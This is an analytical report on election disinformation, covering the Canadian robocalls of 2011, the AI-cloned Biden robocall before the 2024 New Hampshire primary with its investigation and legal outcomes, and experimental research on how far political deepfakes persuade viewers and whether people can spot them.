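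Some calls try to keep people from voting by misleading them about the state of the race, without giving a false date or place to vote. While the polls were still open in Maryland in November 2010, a firm working for the Republican candidate for governor paid for about 15,000 calls to registered Democrats. A woman's voice said that the Democratic governor and President Obama had been successful and that the only thing left was to watch the results on TV.

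Barton also tested procedural deception, though in a mock election. During Virginia's 2009 election for governor, 380 students at a Virginia university registered for an online vote on the same candidates. Everyone who voted entered a draw for $1,000. Barton randomly divided the students into four groups of 95. On election morning, one group received an email from a stranger with the subject line "Election Cancelled". A second group got the same email, six days after a warning about voter suppression. A third group got only the warning, and the control group got neither.

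Turnout was 11.6% in the control group and 6.3% in the group that received only the false message. Barton reports this as a halving of turnout, but the difference was between 11 students voting and 6. If the message had no effect, a drop at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Students who were warned before they received the false message voted at the same rate as the control group. The false message seemed not to affect students with politics-related majors, while turnout among other students was eight to ten percentage points lower than in the control group. These subgroups are even smaller, so this is only weak evidence that the message affected them differently.

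The halving almost certainly overstates what a similar lie would do in a real election. Students had little reason to care about a mock vote beyond the prize, and few people around them would have been talking about it. A voter who hears that an election for governor is off can turn on the news, ask a neighbour or see a queue outside a polling station. The people least likely to check may be those who follow politics least, which would fit Barton's result for the different majors. The warning's effect may carry over better to real elections, because procedural deception usually misstates one fact, such as a date or an address, which officials can publicise in advance.

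### The Canadian robocalls of 2011

On the morning of Canada's federal election, 2 May 2011, voters in Guelph, Ontario, began receiving a recorded message in English and French. A woman who said she was calling on behalf of Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, told them that their polling station had moved because turnout was expected to rise. The Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2013) records that Elections Canada made no such calls. The new addresses were false, and Canadians can vote only at their assigned polling station. Voters elsewhere complained of similar calls, or of rude and badly timed ones from people pretending to represent the Liberals. The callers seemed to target people who had told a canvasser that they would not vote Conservative.

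In *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?*, Cornwall and Kessler (2012) tried to measure how many votes the calls had suppressed. They didn't know who had received a call, but they had a list of 27 of Canada's 308 electoral districts, known as ridings, where voters had reported misleading or harassing calls. The list became public in February 2012, soon after the story broke, and apparently was leaked from inside Elections Canada.

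Cornwall and Kessler found turnout about one point higher in the 27 listed ridings than elsewhere, even after adjusting for each riding's turnout and results in the 2008 election. This is probably because the callers chose close races, which bring more people out to vote, rather than because the calls raised turnout. The average winning margin was 16.3 points in the listed ridings and 22.8 in the rest.

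Cornwall and Kessler therefore compared polling stations within the same riding. An average riding had more than 230 stations, some in neighbourhoods that favoured the Conservatives and some in neighbourhoods that favoured other parties. If the calls kept opposition voters at home, turnout should have fallen most at stations with many opposition voters. A close race or a popular local candidate affects the whole riding, so comparing stations within it largely removes those effects.

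Between 2008 and 2011, turnout across the country fell at opposition-leaning stations relative to Conservative-leaning ones, so Cornwall and Kessler tested whether it fell further in the 27 ridings. Their estimates imply that, in a riding without complaints, turnout at a station where opposition parties won 80% of the vote in 2008 would fall by 2.3 points relative to a station where they won 30%. In one of the 27 ridings, it would fall by about 4.9 points. They attribute the extra 2.6 points to the calls.

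If one polling station had only opposition voters and the other had none, the extra drop in turnout would be 5.1 points, with a standard error of 1.5. Opposition parties had won about 60% of the vote in the 27 ridings, which implies a drop of roughly 3 points there (60% of 5.1). An average listed riding had 83,268 registered voters, so that is about 2,500 fewer votes per riding. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is about 1,000 votes. In six of the 27 ridings, the winner's margin was smaller than 2,500 votes.

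The comparison shows that a turnout gap opened between opposition and Conservative areas, but not which side's turnout changed. Cornwall and Kessler assume that the calls did not affect Conservative voters and that the whole gap came from opposition voters who stayed home. If Conservative volunteers had worked unusually hard to get their own supporters out in those ridings, the same gap would appear even if the calls suppressed no votes. Adjusting for the Conservative candidates' spending did not change the estimate, but spending doesn't capture everything a campaign does. In VoxEU's *Misinformation and elections*, Cornwall and Kessler acknowledge that they can't rule out unobservable differences in campaign intensity.

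They also ran placebo checks, which look for an effect where the calls could not have caused one. If the method finds an effect there too, something other than the calls is probably producing it.

One check used advance, absentee and mobile polls, where many voters had cast their ballots before the calls went out. Mobile polls also don't serve the same people from one election to the next. Cornwall and Kessler found no significant effect and took this as support for their method. But the estimated gap was 17.5 points, more than three times the main result, with a standard error of 20.6. A check that imprecise would probably have missed a 5-point effect.

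In a second, more troubling check, Cornwall and Kessler ran the same analysis on the change between the 2006 and 2008 elections, before the calls took place. The ridings that would later appear on the list already showed an extra drop of 6.1 points in opposition areas (standard error 3.4). That is just short of conventional significance, but slightly larger than the supposed effect of the calls. These ridings may have differed from the rest of the country for reasons unrelated to robocalls.

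Cornwall and Kessler call this result surprising. They argue that if opposition turnout in these places had been in steady decline, stations that lost voters in 2008 should have lost more in 2011, but on average those stations recovered. They also suggest that the callers may have chosen ridings partly by their 2008 turnout, which would make 2008 a bad year for a placebo check. However, the recovery doesn't rule out a slower decline in opposition areas of the listed ridings. If a station's turnout was unusually low in 2008 for some temporary reason, turnout will tend to appear to fall up to 2008 and recover afterwards, whatever the longer trend.

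Cornwall and Kessler also tested how often chance would produce such a result. They set aside the 27 ridings, drew 27 others at random, treated those as if they had received the calls, and repeated this a thousand times. The real result was well outside the range that the random draws usually produced, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But this test can't show whether the calls or some other feature of the ridings caused it.

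The most obvious weakness is that the list of ridings was based on complaints, and people complain more where local parties and newspapers encourage them to. By March 2012 the list had grown to 77 ridings, and the estimate fell from 5.1 points to 0.7, which was not significant. Cornwall and Kessler argue that the later reports were less reliable, since people had by then heard about the scandal and might have misremembered ordinary calls. This is plausible. If none of the 50 or so added ridings had received fraudulent calls, including them should have cut the estimate to about a third of its size, and 0.7 is within the margin of error of that. But the early list was also incomplete. The Federal Court later found that misleading calls had reached at least five ridings that were not on it.

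The study therefore suggests that the calls suppressed some votes, but it is only weak evidence that they suppressed 2,500 per riding. Cornwall and Kessler warn against using their average to question the result in any particular riding.

### The Federal Court's ruling

Eight voters asked the Federal Court to annul the results in six ridings that Conservative candidates had won by margins of 18 to 1,827 votes. Under Canadian law the court could annul a result if fraud had affected it, and the voters argued that the court could also do so if the fraud was serious enough to undermine the integrity of the election.

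In May 2013 the judge, Richard Mosley, found that fraud had occurred. Someone had made misleading calls about polling stations to voters across the country, including in the six ridings, to suppress the votes of people who had said they did not support the Conservatives. The phone numbers most likely came from the Conservative Party's voter database. Mosley did not find that the party or any of its candidates had taken part, or that the party had approved this use of its data.

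The voters had little direct evidence of whether the fraud had changed any result. All eight had voted despite the calls they received. They relied on an automated telephone survey by the polling firm EKOS, which reached 2,872 people in the six ridings about eleven months after the election. Of these, 117 recalled a call telling them that their polling station had moved, and 39 said they had not voted as a result. When the court scaled those answers up to the number of votes cast, the estimated number of suppressed votes exceeded the winner's margin in four of the six ridings, assuming that none of the missing voters would have voted Conservative. In Nipissing-Timiskaming, which the Conservative won by 18 votes, the estimate was 595 suppressed votes, based on seven respondents.

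Mosley accepted the survey as evidence but didn't think it was strong enough to overturn an election. Some people who said the calls had stopped them from voting had earlier told the same survey that they had voted. More respondents said such a call had deterred them in the comparison ridings, which had few or no known complaints, than in the six ridings. EKOS argued that voters in safe seats are easier to deter, but the result still made the survey a poor measure of the calls' effect. Mosley also thought respondents might partly have been remembering different calls, in which a firm working for the Conservatives told large numbers of voters that Elections Canada had changed some polling stations at the last minute.

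An expert hired by the Conservative MPs adjusted the survey's figures until the effect disappeared, and Mosley said the expert had argued like an advocate. A political scientist hired by the voters defended the survey's methods but said it was hard to draw firm conclusions about turnout.

The survey also provides a rough check on Cornwall and Kessler's estimate, although only one of its six ridings was among their 27. About 4% of respondents remembered a call about a changed polling station. If the calls reached a similar share of voters in the 27 ridings, a 3-point drop in turnout would have required roughly three quarters of the people called to stay home. In the survey, the number of people who said a call had stopped them from voting was only a third of the number who remembered getting one, and even that may be too high. Either the calls reached many more people in the 27 ridings than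 the survey suggests, or part of the estimated drop reflects something other than the calls.

Mosley also found that concern for the election's integrity did not justify annulling the results. He said he would not have hesitated to annul them if a winning candidate or a candidate's agent had been involved, even without proof that enough votes had changed. But nobody had produced evidence of such involvement, and he described the effort as widespread but "thinly scattered" outside Guelph. In Guelph, the Liberal candidate had won by more than 6,000 votes.

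The court ruled that the voters had not proved an effect, which does not rule one out. Mosley recognised that proof would be hard to get, since ballots are secret and deterred voters seldom identify themselves. Still, no such voter in the six ridings had come forward, even after months of national coverage, and this counted against the case. One woman did go to court after a misleading call kept her from voting, but the court dismissed her case in October 2012 because she had challenged the result in the riding next to her own.

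## The fake Biden call before the 2024 New Hampshire primary

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats in the state got a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The voice complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into the Republican primary and called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. It told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans to elect Donald Trump again.

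The call urged people to stay home and save their votes for November, though people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. A listener who didn't know that could have thought the call was describing a rule, so it was partly procedural deception, even though it gave no false date or polling place.

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar at Biden's request. The state voted early anyway, and Biden kept his name off the ballot. His supporters there ran a campaign asking people to write it in.

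### Who made the call, and how investigators traced it

Steve Kramer, a political consultant whose firm specialises in getting out the vote, commissioned the call. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which draws on the emails and texts of the people involved, he asked Voice Broadcasting on the Friday before the primary to make about 25,000 robocalls that Sunday night. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, who cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions little more than an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 for the recording.

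Kramer also supplied the phone numbers, in a file whose name suggests it listed people who voted in the state's 2020 Democratic primary. He told Voice Broadcasting to play the message to people who picked up and to answering machines. He chose the caller ID, the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run the write-in campaign. Kramer told investigators he wanted a New Hampshire number because people there would be more likely to answer. Voice Broadcasting added a line telling listeners to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

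Official figures for the size of the operation differ. The best is the FCC's count of 9,581 calls, which comes from the companies' own records. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) gave an earlier estimate, by the call-monitoring service Nomorobo, of 5,000 to 25,000 calls. *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* (2024), given to the US Senate, used the same range for the number of Democratic voters who received the call. Kramer said he sent it to 5,000 people. None of these figures measures how many people listened to the message.

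The first confused recipient called Sullivan at about 6:17 that evening, and by about eight she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. She reported the matter to the state attorney general the next morning. Phone companies can identify who passed a call to them even when the caller ID is false, although Kramer had told the magician that the false caller ID made the call impossible to trace. An industry group traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, which had put many of them on the public network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life Corporation named Voice Broadcasting, which was under the same ownership and had Kramer as its client.

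The public learned Kramer's name from the magician, who went to NBC News on 23 February. Kramer admitted his part three days later and said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reported that he had earlier done paid work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in the primary, but that Kramer said he had acted alone and the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. His account of his motive is hard to assess. He kept quiet for a month, and the magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails, which fits poorly with wanting to warn people. But Kramer also said he had picked Sullivan's number because he knew she would alert the press and the police. Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* reported that Sullivan told the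 jury at his trial that she didn't believe him.

### The fine, the acquittal and the lawsuit

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. US law forbids callers to transmit misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, and the FCC treated the cloned voice and the false message as evidence of that intent. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was deliberate and egregious.

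The FCC also proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo. Phone companies attach a rating to each call that shows how sure they are that the caller has the right to use the number. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) alleged that Lingo had given the fake calls the highest rating, which made other companies less likely to block them or flag them as suspicious. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and agreed to stricter checks on its customers.

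State prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. By the time of the trial he faced 11 counts of each, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer) reports that his lawyers argued the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll without the DNC's approval. They also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary.

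The judge had allowed the straw-poll argument because it was relevant to Kramer's intent. She accepted as fact that the state had held a lawful primary, but the jurors did not have to accept this, according to the Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025). Ramer inferred from the verdict that the jurors agreed with the defence.

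The League of Women Voters, a civic group that encourages people to vote, and three voters who got the call had sued Kramer and the three companies in federal court. They dropped their claims against Lingo in March 2025. Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation settled soon afterwards, agreeing to a plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League. Kramer never appeared in court, so he lost by default. In October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended that he pay each of the three voters $7,500 and that the court ban him for life, nationwide, from election robocalls that use a convincingly faked voice without the speaker's consent. McAuliffe (2025), in *Order*, approved those terms in November, which ended the case. Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

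Nobody in these proceedings had to prove that the call kept anyone from voting. The state's voter suppression law covers attempts, and so does the part of the Voting Rights Act that the League relied on. The FCC had to show only that Kramer meant to deceive. Neither the fine nor the acquittal, therefore, shows whether the call kept anyone from voting.

### Whether it kept anyone at home

In an interview reported in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges* (Ramer and Swenson, 2024), Kramer denied that the call had suppressed turnout and pointed out that Biden had won easily as a write-in candidate. Biden received more than 79,000 write-in votes, according to *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). Phillips came second with about 24,000, roughly 55,000 behind Biden, and about 124,000 people voted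 in the primary.

Like Connolly's landslide in Ireland, Biden's win shows only that the fake did not change who won. If the call had kept 500 of his supporters home, he would have won by 55,000 votes instead of 55,500, and nobody could have detected the difference from the vote totals.

Scanlan told the Senate that turnout was a record for a Democratic primary in which a sitting president was seeking a second term. That makes a collapse in turnout very unlikely, but it has the same limitation as Kramer's argument, because turnout might have been slightly higher without the call. The write-in campaign was also working to bring people out. The call could even have increased turnout overall, because state officials and the press exposed it within a day and some Democrats may have voted because the trick annoyed them.

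Accounts from people who got the call differ. A woman quoted by Fortune (2024) said the voice was convincing. One of the people Sullivan spoke to that evening said she had received a call from President Biden, and asked to come off the list. But according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three voters who sued had realised the call was not from Biden, and all voted.

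These recipients are not typical, because people who recognise a fake are more likely to complain or sue than people who believe it, and someone who believed it and stayed home might never have learned of the deception. Prosecutors identified thirteen recipients for the original indictment, but they charged Kramer with trying to deter them from voting, not with succeeding. Attorney General John Formella said it was unclear how many people had not voted because of the calls, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Hampshire attorney general investigating Texas company allegedly behind Biden robocalls*. Scanlan said much the same.

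Nobody seems to have made the most useful comparison, between the turnout of people whose numbers Voice Broadcasting dialled and that of similar people whose numbers it didn't. The data may exist, because Kramer asked for about 25,000 calls and the company made only 9,581, so his list may have contained thousands of voters it never called. Those voters would make a good control group if the order of dialling had nothing to do with how likely people were to vote. With about 10,000 people called and 15,000 not called, researchers could easily detect a drop in turnout of five percentage points, but not one of 0.3 points.

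### A rough estimate

Without that comparison, the best available approach is to use an effect measured for other robocalls. Kling and Stratmann found that honest calls added about three votes per thousand people called. The first estimate below assumes that the fake call reduced votes by the same amount. The second assumes that it kept 5% of the people called from voting.

| Number of calls | Votes lost at 3 per 1,000 | Votes lost at 5% |
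|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (low end of the official range) | 15 | 250 |
| 9,581 (FCC count) | 29 | 479 |
| 25,000 (high end of the official range) | 75 | 1,250 |

At a rate of three lost votes per thousand calls, even 25,000 calls would have prevented 75 votes, or 0.06% of the votes cast and 0.14% of Biden's lead. At a 5% rate, they would have prevented 1,250 votes, or 1% of the votes cast and 2.3% of his lead. Using the FCC's count of calls, the 5% rate gives 479 votes, less than 1% of the lead.

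The 5% figure is deliberately high. Governor Perry's call in Texas reached 85% of its targets, either live or on an answering machine. If the fake Biden call reached the same share, and half of the people called were going to vote, it would have had to change the plans of about 12% of the intending voters who heard it to produce the 5% figure.

Both estimates assume that each call went to one voter, that everyone who stayed home because of it would have written in Biden's name, and that the call prompted nobody to vote. The last two assumptions make the damage to Biden look larger than it probably was. The first could make it look smaller, because households often have more than one voter. Kling and Stratmann's experiment covered about two registered voters per phone number. If the same was true in New Hampshire and the call affected both voters, every figure in the table would double.

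The weakest assumption is that a deceptive recording discourages voting about as effectively as an honest one encourages it. It might be less effective, since officials were publicly contradicting this one by Monday and some listeners recognised the fake. But it might be more effective, because it seemed to come from the president himself and gave listeners a false reason to stay home. The Canadian calls of 2011 are the closest precedent, but the estimates of their effect are too uncertain to use here.

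In a race decided by a few hundred votes, the result could depend on which of the two rates applies. Suppose a candidate would have won by 300 votes and someone made 9,581 such calls to that candidate's supporters. The candidate would lose 29 votes and still win at three per thousand, but would lose 479 and be defeated at 5%. Erasing the lead would take just over 100,000 calls at the lower rate and about 6,000 at the higher one.

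The caller would also have to know whom to call. Tracy's *AG Identifies Texas Firms Linked To AI Robocalls Purporting To Be Biden* reports that, according to Formella, the New Hampshire calls were not confined to one part of the state. Only a fraction of them would therefore have reached voters in any one local contest. A caller with a poor list would also deter some supporters of the candidate the calls were meant to help. If 60% of the 479 people who stayed home favoured one candidate and 40% the other, the margin would move by only about 96 votes.

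## Whether fake video and audio persuade the people who see or hear them

The fake Biden call tried to keep voters at home, but most political deepfakes try to make people think worse of someone. Researchers have tested several of these on volunteers. The fakes usually damaged the politician's reputation somewhat, but not reliably more than the same lie in writing. It is much less clear whether the damage would last until an election or change anyone's vote.

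### What ordinary campaigning achieves

The best benchmark for political ads comes from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on 49 ads in 29 separate weeks between March and election day (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*). In each of those weeks, 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched either current campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then immediately answered questions about the candidates. About 34,000 people took part in total.

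On average, an ad moved people's opinion of a candidate 0.049 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effects were similarly small for independents, Democrats and Republicans, and attack ads worked about as well as positive ones.

These figures are for one extra ad in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, so they don't show the effect of a whole campaign. Coppock and colleagues point out that small effects could add up to something important if each further ad works nearly as well as the last.

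The individual experiments gave much more erratic results. Four of the 59 found a statistically significant effect on opinion, and in three of those four the ad seemed to backfire. The largest swings were about half a point, ten times the average. Chance would produce roughly this much variation in samples of that size. But if journals had published only those four results, readers would have concluded that ads have large effects and looked for reasons why some backfire. Most deepfake experiments test only one or two fakes, so a striking result from one experiment could mislead readers in the same way.

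Field experiments in real campaigns give similar results. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 American studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and ads. Where possible, it estimated the effect on people the campaign actually reached. The table shows the average effect on support for the candidate or side the campaign backed.

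| Type of contest and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

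The effect in the first row is equivalent to persuading about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic reading of the evidence is one in 175. In nine further experiments that they ran themselves, doorstep conversations also had an average effect of zero.

Their explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most follow their party. Primaries and ballot measures have no party labels beside the options, so a message can have more effect. The estimate for primaries is very uncertain, though, because it combines an effect of only 0.4 points from Governor Perry's robocall in Texas with huge effects from a few small studies.

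This explanation fits a deepfake less well than an ordinary ad, because a convincing fake can show voters an invented scandal that is new to them. Kalla and Broockman say that their results do not cover what happens when a candidate's positions or press coverage change, and a scandal that people believe is more like such a change than like another leaflet. They also found that campaigns could sometimes persuade carefully chosen voters by telling them about a candidate's unusually unpopular position. Zero effect is therefore a good first guess for an AI-made ad that repeats a familiar attack, but a worse one for a believable fake of a candidate taking a bribe.

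Online ads have also had little effect on actual votes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran ads in randomly chosen precincts, where people saw them or scrolled past them as they normally would. The ads appeared more than 1.1 million times, and their effect on the Democratic vote share was small and fairly precisely estimated.

### How long persuasion lasts

Two of the studies that Kalla and Broockman pooled measured the effect of early campaigning twice. In one, television ads raised support for a candidate by 5.4 points when researchers asked straight away, but the later estimate was −0.2 points. In the other, the estimated effect of mailed leaflets fell from 3.0 points to −0.7. Both effects had apparently disappeared before election day.

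Baum and colleagues found longer-lasting effects, though on policy issues rather than candidates. They randomly assigned Americans to partisan news or to nonpolitical material, such as a clip about making a fried chicken sandwich, and questioned them again about a week later. In the video experiment, people chose which of nine big companies the government should break up. Viewers of an MSNBC clip in favour of break-ups chose 0.49 more companies than the control group at first and 0.23 more a week later. A Fox News clip against break-ups lowered the number by 0.31 at first and by 0.11 a week later, when the effect was no longer statistically significant.

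Their results for written articles were less consistent. The effect of a Fox article against break-ups had almost disappeared a week later, while the effect of the MSNBC article did not fade. Baum and colleagues chose issues that divide politicians within each party because people's opinions on those are easier to change. Opinions of a well-known candidate are probably harder to change, and voters hear about candidates every day, so competing messages may make the effect fade sooner.

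Repetition could matter a great deal for synthetic media, since the same fake may appear in someone's feed many times. Baum and colleagues tried to test whether a second article adds to the effect of the first, but their estimates were far too imprecise to tell. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from six times the effect of one to almost five times that effect in the opposite direction. The researchers calculate that even if the second article had as much effect as the first, an experiment would need at least 11,000 participants to detect it. Some earlier research they cite found that a second exposure adds to the effect, but by less than the first.

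### Experiments with deepfakes of politicians

In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues reported one of the first experiments with a custom-made political deepfake. They trained software on about 25 hours of footage of a leading Dutch Christian Democrat to produce a five-second clip in which he jokes, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." In October 2019 they showed 278 people either this clip or the real footage it was based on.

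People who saw the fake gave the politician an average rating of 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.62 in the control group. Their opinion of his party was not significantly lower. The experiment did not measure how participants intended to vote.

Dobber and colleagues also tested whether targeting makes a deepfake more effective. They expected the joke to do more harm among Christians, but the significant drop came among people who were not religious. They found some evidence that targeting worked only among Christians who prayed at least weekly and had voted for the party in the past five years. That comparison involved 14 people who saw the fake and 10 who didn't, too few to show much.

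Past supporters of the party as a whole rated the politician almost the same whether they saw the fake (4.89) or the real clip (4.95). Among everyone else, the rating was 4.12 for those who saw the fake and 4.54 for those who saw the real clip. Only 60 participants were past supporters, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on them. If the pattern is real, the fake mainly lowered opinions of the politician among people who were already unlikely to vote for him.

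The philosopher Cailin O'Connor suggested that video itself makes a fake more persuasive. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, using a professional actor and an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who had run for president.

In an experiment in autumn 2020, 5,724 Americans scrolled through a mock Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic primary candidates. Some feeds also contained a made-up scandal, presented as a deepfake video, a fake audio recording, a written story or a comic impersonation. Others contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra. The deepfake deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024).

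Nieman Lab reported that the deepfake also lowered people's rating of Warren by about 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This drop was not significantly larger than those caused by the audio, the text or the attack ad. Warren had left the presidential race months earlier, so the experiment measured her reputation rather than votes. The result is consistent with earlier research, cited by Baum and colleagues, in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

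If text works about as well as a deepfake, using AI adds little to the effect on each person reached. It could still increase the total effect, because people might share a video that they would ignore as a written rumour.

Deepfake tools have improved since 2020. In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) tested whether homemade deepfakes of invented political scandals gave people false memories of the events. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6% of people who read about an event later remembered it as real, compared with 14% for homemade audio or video and 25% for a higher-quality deepfake from a paid service.

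That suggests better fakes plant more false memories, in which case current generators might do more harm than the older experiments found. But Murphy and colleagues concluded that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text. In some cases the fakes reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but a drop that large was not typical. The effect on political attitudes was modest overall, and one of the two stories had no effect.

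Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested whether the damage lasts beyond the first questionnaire. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), they surveyed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week. The deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they depicted, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. Participants saw the clips in 2021, so the study did not test current generators.

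On a common scale from 0 to 100, the average ad in 2016 moved opinion by 1.2 points, the Dutch deepfake by 5.2 and the Warren deepfake by about 4.5. This rough comparison is weak evidence that deepfakes are about four times as powerful as ads. The margin of error for the Dutch clip runs from about 1 point to 9, so its true effect could be as small as an ad's. The Warren experiment allows a fairer comparison than one between different studies, because it also showed an attack ad to similar people and asked them the same questions. The deepfake did not do significantly more damage than the ad.

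### Newer experiments that ask something else

For the June 2026 Utah Valley University study *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented ballot measure about housing assistance. Each person then watched one of four videos, in which a real or AI-generated speaker argued for or against the measure, and answered again. The researchers made the synthetic videos with publicly available tools. The real and synthetic videos did not differ significantly in how much people's answers changed. Amacher and colleagues concluded that deepfakes influence opinion "just as effectively as real media".

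The experiment does not show that either kind of video persuaded anyone. It had no group that watched no video, and some people will change their answer when they see the same question twice. Amacher and colleagues also averaged the sizes of the changes and ignored their direction. If one viewer moves a step towards "yes" after a video in favour of the measure and another moves a step towards "no", the average change is one step, even though there is no net shift in opinion.

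The synthetic speakers made the same argument as a real speaker, about a measure with no party label, and did not confess to a crime or insult a religion. The study is therefore more useful as evidence about AI-made campaign material than about fabricated scandals. Viewers found the synthetic speakers about as trustworthy and persuasive as the real ones, so a campaign that replaces an actor with AI may lose little, at least while viewers don't know the speaker is synthetic.

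In an experiment in India by Neyazi, Tan and Kuru, 1,627 participants read news stories that differed in how they covered the use of deepfakes in the 2024 national election campaign. Reading that the opposing side was using more deepfakes did not further polarise attitudes to parties, coalitions or leaders. Press coverage of the other side's deepfakes may therefore do little to harden partisan feeling, but the experiment did not test the effect of the deepfakes themselves.

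### Whether people can recognise a fake

After the Utah participants had given their opinions, the researchers told them that the video might have been AI-generated and asked them to guess whether it was. Of those who had seen a synthetic video, only 16.4% called it a deepfake, while 58.7% thought it was real and the rest were unsure. Participants were right more often about real footage, which about half of its viewers identified as real, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). But this was because they tended to assume that any video was real, which was their guess 56.5% of the time, rather than because they could tell the two kinds apart. Across all the videos, 19.3% of guesses were "deepfake", so people applied the word to real videos more often than to synthetic ones.

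Knowing about deepfakes didn't help people judge whether a video was real. People who said they were not at all familiar with deepfakes identified their video correctly 41.9% of the time, compared with 40.5% for people who said they were extremely familiar. One participant who was shown a deepfake judged it authentic and said that knowing the common signs, such as unnatural facial movements, had helped.

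This participant was following the standard advice to look for visible flaws. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), a paper on how well people detect synthetic video, says that flaws such as odd movements, extra limbs and inconsistent lighting are still the main sign of AI generation. The advice works only while fakes have these flaws, and a viewer who finds none may become more confident that a good fake is real.

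People also judge a video by whether the event in it is plausible. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked their participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. 89% identified a fake in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election, but only 21% spotted one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. Lucas argues that this limits the harm, because more scandalous fakes are less believable. That seems right for the extremes, but a fake could still be both damaging and in character, such as one showing a politician being rude about voters in private.

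In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 people. Participants found the same deepfakes harder to spot when the audio came from the best text-to-speech software than when it came from a voice actor. They judged speeches more accurately when they could see and hear them than when they had only a transcript, so they were relying on how the politician spoke as well as on what the politician said.

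A robocall removes most of those clues because the listener has no picture, phone lines reduce sound quality, and the message may last only thirty seconds. A cloned voice is therefore probably more convincing on the phone than in a laboratory, where people listen to clear recordings and expect questions about them. Listeners can still notice that the message itself is strange. All three voters who sued over the Biden call realised it was fake, perhaps because they found it odd that a president would tell people not to vote for him.

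### Whether labels and warnings remove the effect

Telling people that a video is fake may not undo its effect on their opinions. According to PsyPost, deepfakes in the experiments by Hameleers and colleagues damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the clips were fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Clark and Lewandowsky reported in 2026 that deepfake videos still influenced people after a warning. Similarly, Nyhan and colleagues found that fact-checks of Trump corrected people's beliefs but barely changed their opinion of him.

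A fake clip could keep hurting a politician after it has been corrected in at least two ways. Viewers may accept that the clip is fake but suspect that the politician privately thinks something similar. Or they may remember the clip but forget the correction. The second would make a fake released early in a campaign more dangerous than its immediate effect suggests, since voters might still remember the insult weeks later.

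Murphy and colleagues had more success. In a follow-up with 300 people, they found that the false stories had no lasting, measurable effect on participants' beliefs or memories after participants were clearly told which stories were false. But a debriefing is much stronger than a label, because the people who carried out the deception identify the false story and explain what they did to someone who agreed to take part in a study. A small grey line of text under a political ad does none of this, and many viewers won't notice it.

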